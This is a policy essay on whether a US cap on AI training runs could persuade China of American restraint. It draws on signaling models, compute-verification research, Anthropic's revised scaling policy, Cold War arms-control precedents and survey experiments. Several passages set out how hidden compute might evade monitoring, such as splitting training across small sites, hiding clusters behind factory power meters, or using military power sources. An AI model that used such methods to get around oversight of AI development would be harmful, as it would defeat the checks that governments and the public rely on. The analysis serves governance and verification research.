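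Beijing could make a limit a better test of sincerity by staying a little suspicious. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising rival can keep up some opposition whatever the rival does, so that the rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Suppose a sincere US government loses 3 by adopting a limit and a dominance-seeking one loses 4.5. If China's trust brings either government a benefit of 5, both adopt the limit. If China withholds some of its trust and the benefit falls to 4, only the sincere government does.

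Real governments are less predictable than this, so Beijing would have to think in probabilities. Suppose it starts with a 20% belief that Washington is sincere. It also thinks that a sincere government would adopt a certain limit 60% of the time, and a dominance-seeker 20% of the time. After the United States adopts the limit, Beijing should put the chance of sincerity at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

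or 43%. If both kinds of government were equally likely to adopt the limit, the estimate would stay at 20%, whether the shared rate was 5% or 95%. If Washington refused the limit in the first example, Beijing's estimate would fall only to 11%. A government that China already distrusts loses little by refusing, which may be one reason why so few rivals try to reassure each other.

If Beijing put the chance that Washington is sincere at 43%, it would still think Washington was probably insincere. A second limit with the same adoption rates could raise the estimate to about 69%, but only if the two decisions were independent. They probably would not be, because a dominance-seeker that had adopted one limit as a false signal would be more willing to adopt another.

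### If the American lead became overwhelming

In the cases so far, both governments gain the same amount from being believed. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest, of GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, study a case in which the dominance-seeker gains far more. If powerful AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, it could get its way in every dispute for as long as it liked. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can be sure this is possible, but a rival might fear it enough to attack first. They ask how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to "trample" them, their term for threatening a rival's survival.

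They identify two problems. The *power-shift problem* is that a signal sent today has to indicate how the United States would behave once nobody could resist it. A penalty that looks large now might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The *type-shift problem* is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

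Americans have had the same doubts about China. Yoder notes that China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but that American observers knew a hostile China would also have cooperated while it was weak. If AI made the United States much stronger, Chinese observers would have equally good reason to discount its earlier restraint.

Up-front sunk costs fail to reveal sincerity in this setting because an aggressive government would spend more on the signal than a restrained one. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a signal that prevented the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain dominance. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government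 would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since a government bears them whatever it does later.

Penalties that depend on later behavior are more promising, but in this example they would have to exceed 50. Damage to America's reputation probably would not be that large, because a country that could defeat every rival would have less need of their good opinion. Patell and Guest therefore consider stranger arrangements, such as the United States putting a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back.

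A *foreclosure guarantee* would remove the option of trampling. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so even when the government asks. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret model without the restriction. An AI system that helped only with ordinary science might still discover something the military could turn into a weapon, and a restricted model might help engineers build an unrestricted successor.

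The problem is hardest if the rival is certain of the worst. Patell and Guest point out that Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to trample China. Suppose Beijing gives each of these a 50% chance and treats them as independent. The chance of all three is then 12.5%. If Beijing would take extreme action only above 10%, Washington has to lower just one of the estimates from 50% to 40%, which doesn't require proving that its intentions are good. Beijing may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would only have to last until then.

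Changing intentions make the task even harder. In the paper's model, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive is less than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If China puts these harms at 10 and 100, the chance has to stay below 10%. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that the next election will bring in a new party, and a 30% chance that the new president would then abandon restraint. The combined risk is 15%, which is too high even if Beijing fully trusts the current president.

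Patell and Guest study how the United States would use powerful AI and set aside the option of not building it, so their findings apply only partly to a cap on training. The type-shift problem applies in full, since a new government could repeal the cap. The argument about sunk costs applies to the money and paperwork a cap requires, but much less to the progress it prevents. In their model, an aggressive government sends a costly signal and still gets the prize. A long cap delays the prize and gives China time to catch up, so China has less to fear even from an American government it does not trust.

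The best theoretical reason to prefer a cap to other signals seems to be that, while it lasts, it works much like a foreclosure guarantee, and nobody has to teach a powerful model to refuse orders. A short halt is less useful because an aggressive government could wait six months and then resume while still slightly ahead.

### What China could check

Secret cheating would undermine the test as well as the cap. If the dominance-seeker could do half of the forbidden training in secret, its loss from the cap would fall from 8 to about 4. That is less than the benefit of 5, so it would adopt the cap and cheat.

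Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100 chips. One image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

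Beijing could get a rough idea from satellite images of whether American developers were obeying a cap near today's largest runs, but it would need much more than images to check a very low cap. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the state laws, but less than three days to reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴.

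Investigators might miss even a large site if its owner deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million untraced. They conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, but it would be difficult to hide.

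A developer could also split a training run across hundreds of small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for clusters of 16 H100 chips. Each cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and few businesses use that much day and night. Utilities already find loads like this. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as one of these clusters. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% after it began comparing the power entering and leaving parts of its network.

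A cluster is harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory that uses far more power. Inspectors would then have to visit sites, and Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make now. They would have fewer places to search if the whole cluster were hidden at one site. Parshall calculates that a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 20,000 chips, and that only about 50 American industrial sites use enough power to disguise them.

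These methods would help the United States enforce a cap much more than they would help China verify it. American utilities hold the power data, and American officials would carry out the inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. If the United States adopted a cap without an agreement, China would have satellite images, published records and its own spies, but no right to inspect power meters.

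Outside monitors can also use electricity data to learn a good deal about what the chips are doing in data centers that a company has declared. The software in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) recognizes training in almost every five-minute window if the operator doesn't try to disguise it. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, a practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

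*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged that governments could learn to verify rules for AI development in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trusted to analyze the results without revealing company secrets. A cap that Congress passed in 2027 might therefore take effect before China had a good way to check it.

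A ban on automated AI research would be even harder to check, because an AI agent that designs experiments can run on the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. Publishing verification methods could also help people evade restrictions, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

#### Classified work

Compliance is hardest to check inside the US government. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a cap might also learn which sites do national-security work and how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to ask for still more access.

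A military project might not appear on the power grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on that scale. Patell and Guest describe a category of secret Pentagon program whose details the defense secretary can restrict to the leaders of a few congressional committees and selected staff. If most members of Congress could not find out whether such a program was training a forbidden model, China could hardly be confident that none was.

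Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon stop using this category for weapons derived from AI. Congress could add a clause applying the cap to models built for the government. Each change would entitle more Americans to object to a violation, though neither would let Beijing see inside a classified site.

Beijing would also have to decide how much doubt it could accept, and science cannot settle that. Daley recalls the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, but seismologists had set neither number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

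Visible compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic might persuade China that American companies had slowed down, but it would be weaker evidence about the American state. Satellite images, company accounts and employees' statements could support a Chinese government's belief in an American cap if it was already inclined to believe in one, though a sceptical government could always argue that the Pentagon was still developing frontier AI.

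### What Anthropic did with its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the clearest recent example of an American AI developer binding itself, and it also shows how easily such a promise can change. In the May 2025 version (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic first made the commitment in September 2023.

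Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It kept some stricter commitments, which apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

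Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the federal government had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the best state hackers.

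Anthropic cited competition when it explained the policy. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that achieving a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust and says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky may well be right about what the policy's designers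 wanted, but a signal depends on what its audience understood, and readers of the 2025 version could reasonably have taken it as a promise.

The penalty for changing the policy appears to have been small. Critics objected, but three months later Anthropic had no trouble raising money. It revised the policy again in April, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. One of the April changes made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It used that freedom to delay training in November. A reader in Beijing could count the delay in Anthropic's favor and still have no reason to expect another.

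Anthropic gave up a unilateral promise because competitors might not stop. This should worry supporters of a national cap, because a president could make the same argument about China. Each month that a cap let Chinese developers gain ground would help convince Beijing of US sincerity, but it would also make Washington more tempted to lift the cap.

### How easily Washington could undo a limit

A president can issue or cancel an executive order quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's promise to pause.

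In *We're not ready*, an older post, Karnofsky considered a pause based on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn. He thought, with little confidence, that such a pause would be bad if officials also enforced it unevenly and it did not slow progress in hardware and algorithms. Presumably the danger is that progress would jump when developers restarted with more chips and better methods.

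State laws are safer from a change of president, but Congress could override them all with one act. Chinese officials can also see from Trump's order against these laws that the federal government is trying to weaken the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers. Even if every challenge to them fails, it would be hard to present them as evidence of what the federal government wants.

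A federal statute would be much harder to remove. To repeal it, opponents would need a House majority, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But a president who disliked the law could decline to enforce it. In 2024, Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while his administration arranged a sale. China had good reason to follow that case closely. A cap would be less vulnerable to this if Congress also let state attorneys general sue developers that broke it.

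A treaty is the hardest of these commitments to make, since two-thirds of the Senate must consent, but it may be easier to leave than a statute is to repeal. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving Russia six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. A treaty would still give China things that an American statute could not, including a right to inspections and notice before the limit ended. Congress could also make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested that rule.

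| Commitment | Who must agree to make it | Who can undo it | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months |
| Executive order | The president | That president or any later one | Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months |
| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Congress, by the same process; a president can decline to enforce it | The TikTok law stayed on the books while Trump suspended enforcement |
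| Treaty | The president, two-thirds of the Senate and the other country | Presidents have withdrawn alone, usually after a notice period | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost 30 years |

The legal form of a limit matters less if voters would punish a president for lifting it, but they may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Yoder reviews experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish them at all. Many voters like a leader who looks tough, so a president who ended an AI cap because China was catching up might even gain support.

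The voters most likely to defend a cap are those who want it for their own safety, whatever China thinks. If an accident had frightened them, a president who lifted the cap would be breaking a promise to Americans, which is politically riskier than breaking one to Beijing. A cap with this support would be a weaker signal to China, but it would be more likely to survive an election, and while it lasted it would restrain a US government that China did not trust.

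## Whether one side's restraint has moved a rival before

Governments have limited their own weapons several times in the hope that a rival would do the same. Of the five best-known attempts since 1960, two brought a matching step within weeks, one led to a treaty that the rival secretly broke, and one went unmatched for a year and a half. In the most recent, the United States pledged in 2022 to stop destroying satellites in missile tests, and China declined to make the same pledge.

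### Two restraints that the Soviet Union matched

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President Kennedy said that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none. The promise had no legal force, and Kennedy called it no substitute for a treaty. Moscow could check it easily, because atmospheric explosions scatter radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far from the test site.

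Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. On 2 July Nikita Khrushchev offered a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. He had rejected a similar Western proposal the year before. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, 56 days after the speech.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated Kennedy's 1963 suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests as good evidence that small gestures can reduce tension. But Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow before Kennedy announced the suspension. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both men eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarreling with Mao. The United States also gave up little, since both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and went on testing underground for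 decades. Kennedy's promise can't have proved much about American intentions, and more likely gave Khrushchev an occasion to accept something he had come to want.

China denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud. It was about to test its first bomb, which it did in October 1964, and it kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Beijing thought two countries that no longer needed atmospheric tests were trying to stop others from starting them. Chinese critics of Dario Amodei's plan for pacing AI make much the same complaint.

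The second success came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He did not wait for negotiations, but he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised to destroy the same kinds of ground-based weapon and to bring tactical weapons ashore. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Bush had not requested.

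Susan Koch, a former US arms control official, describes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) how quickly Bush's staff assembled the initiatives after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. They feared that a collapsing Soviet state would lose track of its warheads. The American weapons had lost most of their purpose, since short-range missiles in a reunited Germany could mostly hit countries the United States no longer expected to fight. Bush therefore gave up little and had much to gain from a Soviet reply.

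Both countries withdrew thousands of warheads, although neither promise was legally binding and neither country could inspect the other's arsenal. The exchange worked fast because Gorbachev also wanted the weapons back under guard, but it gave neither side a way to settle a dispute once that shared interest had faded. American officials later accused Russia of failing to do everything it had promised, and without inspections, outsiders still have to estimate how many tactical warheads it kept.

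### A broken treaty and an unmatched moratorium

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He ordered the military to plan the destruction of its stocks and limited research to defense, without asking Moscow for anything in return. The historian Jonathan Tucker explains in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that Nixon's advisers doubted the weapons' military value and thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. They also worried that poorer countries would copy a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. By that reasoning, the United States was safer if no country, including itself, had biological weapons.

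At first only Nixon's order bound the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, turned the renunciation into a legal duty for every country that joined, including the Soviet Union. It had no inspection system. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own program. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat to develop biological weapons under the cover of a civilian organization that made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas,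 covers this history in detail.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had just hidden their program better. Washington may have encouraged that belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret US biological program, apparently to make the Soviets waste money. If he was right, American intelligence was undermining Nixon's signal.

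The case resembles AI more closely than the nuclear ones do, because Biopreparat could hide weapons research inside a civilian industry that used the same equipment. It also shows that a rival's signature is weak evidence that the rival has changed its mind. Nixon's restraint helped secure a treaty, but the Soviet Union continued its weapons research after signing it.

In 1985 the Soviet Union went first. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and repeatedly extended the halt when the United States did not join. He gave up more than Kennedy had with his suspension, because the halt covered underground tests, the only kind either country still held, and the United States carried out more than 20 while the Soviet Union carried out none. Gorbachev could end the moratorium at any time, and did in February 1987, after almost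 19 months.

Reagan's officials called the Soviet pause in nuclear testing propaganda. They said that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests and could easily stop for a while, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, and that nobody could be sure of detecting small explosions. Many of these objections closely resemble ones raised in China today. Researchers at Fudan University, for example, found the timing of Anthropic's pause proposal suspicious and doubted that anyone could verify a pause.

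Gorbachev tried to answer the objection about detection. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives such scientists considerable credit for Soviet restraint in general. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests, but it backed down before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October.

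The moratorium therefore persuaded some Americans but not the ones who ran nuclear policy. Congress halted American testing in 1992, a year after Gorbachev's second moratorium and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. This is a discouraging precedent for an American president who adopts a six-month AI limit hoping for a quick Chinese response.

### The anti-satellite pledge and China

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Such tests leave debris that can damage other satellites for years. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, creating more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. The United States had last shot down a satellite in 2008, and Russia had shot one down five months before Harris's announcement.

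The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It already knew that it could hit a satellite, and it kept the type of missile it had used to do so. It could still test those missiles without hitting anything and develop other weapons, such as jammers. Harris's announcement was a policy statement that any later president could reverse. Breaking the pledge in secret would be almost impossible, though, because radars in many countries would detect the debris.

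China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed an arms race in space but also opposed using arms control as a cover for one country's military advantage. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to adopt an American-backed resolution calling on all countries to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against it. Chinese diplomats objected that the resolution dealt with only one kind of test and left countries free to build, deploy and use weapons in space.

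In 2008, China and Russia proposed their own draft treaty, which would have banned placing weapons in orbit. Washington rejected it partly because it would still have allowed ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which China had just demonstrated. Each side was offering to ban what worried it most about the other. The same could easily happen with AI. Washington might propose a limit on the size of training runs, and Beijing might answer that the real danger is one country controlling the world's supply of chips.

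The pledge did influence other governments, more than 30 of which made the same commitment. Most were American allies or partners. China had not destroyed a satellite for 15 years when Harris announced the pledge, so its continued restraint can't be credited to her. This is the only one of the five cases in which Americans aimed a signal partly at today's Chinese leadership, but the United States gave up so little that the case is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a signal requiring a large sacrifice. It does suggest that Beijing would respond similarly to an AI limit that required little sacrifice.

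### Experiments on the cost of a signal

Historians can't observe how Khrushchev would have responded in 1963 if the United States had given up more by suspending its nuclear tests. Experiments can vary how much the sender of a signal gives up while holding everything else constant, but their subjects are volunteers, not national leaders.

Quek tested his four kinds of signaling cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek told some that the signal had cost X nothing, others that it had cost 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and others the full 10. They judged how likely X was to carry out its threat, which gave a credibility score from 0 to 6.

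| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost did not raise the scores for the first three kinds. They fell slightly, though the drops could be chance. Quek suggests that people may read a half-hearted signal as evidence that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a serious one. A cost of 10 clearly raised the score for sunk costs and tied hands. For installment costs, the rise over a free signal was too small to rule out chance, apparently because people discount costs that a government has only promised to bear.

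Reducible costs were the exception, in that even a small one helped. In this experiment, X got its whole payment back if it kept its word, so respondents could easily see why it would. Washington could copy this design by depositing money with a neutral institution that would return it only if an AI limit lasted its full term.

Comparisons within a row of the table are safer than comparisons between rows. In the first column, where the signal cost nothing, the averages should be similar whichever kind of cost was being tested, but they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek's wording must account for most of this difference. People who read that X would "pay a cost of 0" whether or not it fulfilled the threat found X more believable than people who read that it would get back "a value of 0". The gap of 1.34 points is larger than the effect of a maximum cost in three of the four rows.

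That experiment also concerned threats. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), a laboratory study of reassurance, comes closer to the AI problem. At Purdue University, 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played a two-round game for money. The computer made each player "benign" or "hostile" and told them only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two, or two in three. In the second round, a benign player earned most ($1) if both cooperated, while a hostile player earned most by betraying a partner who cooperated. The first round worked the same way, but its stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to double.

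The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a formal model to argue that two benign sides can always identify each other by choosing a first step of the right size. If the step is too small, hostile players will also take it to deceive the other side, and if it is too large, benign players won't risk it. In an experiment, students behaved roughly as he predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of first-round cooperators were benign. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% were, but few benign players were willing to risk that much. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between.

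Treating the students as stand-ins for governments is a stretch, but it gives a feel for the sizes. About half of all players were benign, so cooperation at the highest stakes was some 5.7 times as common among benign players as among hostile ones (0.85/0.15). At the lowest stakes the ratio was at most 1.5. If Beijing began with a 20% belief that Washington was sincere, the costly step would raise this to

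(0.2 × 5.7) / (0.2 × 5.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.59

or 59%, while the cheap one would raise it to 27% at best.

Suspicion reduced cooperation more than Kydd's model predicts. When players thought there was only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even with moderate stakes. This happened even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen payoffs to favor cooperation. Beijing probably puts the chance that Washington is benign no higher than one in three. Respondents to the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, though they still supported trade with it.

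### Experiments on promises and power

A limit on American AI is partly a promise about what the United States will do when it is stronger. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested how people judge such promises. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promises peaceful relations in return. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept a territorial deal with Vietnam for five years, and others that it had gone back to demand more.

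A record of restraint raised belief in China's promise by about 0.34 points on a five-point scale and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Military superiority lowered belief in the promise by about 0.2 points but raised belief in the threat by twice as much. This suggests that, with the roles reversed, China will believe US promises less as AI makes the United States more powerful, unless Washington has built a record of keeping them.

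Respondents who read that China had been content with half of the Paracel Islands still expected it to follow through on its threat in the East China Sea. This record of restraint did not make the threat any less credible to them, which bears on the fear that a limit on American developers would look like weakness.

The American record is mixed. Cebul and colleagues note that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003 after repeatedly seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011, the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow him.

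*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) reports a later experiment on how breaking a promise of restraint affects a country's reputation. In May 2024, Takei gave 1,515 American adults a scenario in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup broke an earlier commitment to peace or restraint. This separates the effect of the broken promise from that of the aggressive act, two things Cebul's team had combined.

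The broken promise lowered respondents' belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points, and the share fell by five percentage points, a drop too small to rule out chance. If Chinese people judge a rival in the same way, an American president who lifted an AI cap early would lose more credibility in China than in an allied country such as Britain. That prospect gives a president some reason to keep the cap. But the broken promise did not make respondents significantly less willing to work with either country, so a president who expects cooperation to continue anyway has less to fear from lifting the cap early.

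### Chinese respondents and people who govern

Almost all of these people were Americans. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) is the most relevant work with Chinese respondents. It reports parallel survey experiments run in China and the United States in early 2020 and mid-2023 on the security dilemma, in which each side arms for defense and the other sees a threat. Bell and Quek reminded respondents of things that ought to make the other country seem less dangerous, such as economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fears feed the other's. The reminders did not easily reduce the sense of threat. A reminder is much weaker than an act, so the result is stronger evidence that American speeches would fail to reassure China than that an American cap would.

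In another pair of surveys, Quek, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger also found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both publics, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how Chinese officials, or even ordinary Chinese people, interpret a binding limit on American AI developers. A university in Shanghai or Hong Kong could run one for very little money.

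Experiments with officials are rare in any country. The best American sample is in Lin and Ralston's *The Elusive Consensus* (2026), which surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts, including about 250 former senior officials, and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. Respondents read one of several Chinese attempts to reassure Americans about China's infrastructure lending in Africa. One was costly (China was forgiving and restructuring debt), one promised gains for everybody, and one complained of American double standards. The experts and the public did not share a single view of the Chinese threat or of the signals. Chinese officials may be just as divided over an American signal.

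People also interpret a signal to fit what they already believe, according to Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), *The Price of Peace*. Quek told his respondents exactly what the signal had cost, but a Chinese analyst has to estimate the cost of an American cap from company accounts and satellite pictures. An analyst who already thinks that Anthropic exaggerates for profit can always estimate it at close to nothing. Governments mostly make such assessments in groups, which may not help. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups changed their assessments of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did after receiving new information.

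One line of research suggests that letting China catch up could make it more nervous. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that Americans who thought about their country's rising power saw more threat than those who thought about its decline. In Cold War documents, American officials who felt powerful also tended to perceive greater threats from the Soviet Union and China. If Chinese officials are similar, a cap on US developers that narrowed the gap might reassure them less than its designers hoped.

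### Conditions for a reply in kind

The historical cases involve leaders with a great deal to lose, but there are only five. They are also famous, which probably makes restraint look more effective than it is, since few historians write about gestures that a rival ignored. The experiments can isolate a cause, but their subjects risk at most a few dollars. Findings supported by both kinds of evidence deserve more weight. Both suggest that a sincere signal can fail when distrust is deep, as Gorbachev found with Reagan and as students with benign intentions found with each other.

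In laboratory experiments, signals worked better when the sender gave up more, but the Cold War cases don't follow that pattern. The restraints of 1963 and 1991 required little sacrifice and brought a quick reply, while the 1985 moratorium required a large sacrifice and brought none. This is probably because the experiments mostly tested whether people believed a signal, whereas the historical cases depend on whether a government copied it. Khrushchev and Gorbachev answered within weeks because they had their own reasons to stop. American restraint may have done little more than show them that stopping was safe.

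The table compares the two successes with a law capping American training runs at today's largest size.

| Condition | 1963 | 1991 | A compute cap now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival had its own reasons to stop | Yes, after a long test series and the Cuban crisis | Yes, to secure its warheads | Few so far |
| Stopping cost the first mover little | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rival could answer with the same step | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the same ceiling favors whoever is behind |
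| The government owned what it limited | Yes | Yes | No, private companies do |
| The first mover kept its basic security | Yes, a nuclear arsenal | Yes, long-range nuclear weapons | Yes, unless AI can overcome nuclear deterrence |
| The rival could check | Yes | Mostly not | For the largest data centers, roughly |

The commercial difference between these cases and AI is the hardest to overcome. The United States earned no revenue from atmospheric nuclear tests or from the tactical warheads that Bush removed from navy ships. AI is the main source of growth for some of the largest American companies, and Chinese developers hope it will be the same for them. If American models stopped improving for a year, Chinese companies would have a chance to win American developers' customers. To match the cap, China's leaders would have to give up that chance, even if the cap had convinced them that the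 Americans meant well.

A cap that costs American companies a lot is therefore more likely to be believed than Kennedy's suspension was, but less likely to be copied. Limits on capabilities that neither country much wants to sell would be closer to the 1963 case. Both governments would probably be glad if no company released a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and hardly any paying customers would miss that ability. But inspectors would find that ability much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. The nearest precedent for that problem is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated for almost two decades.
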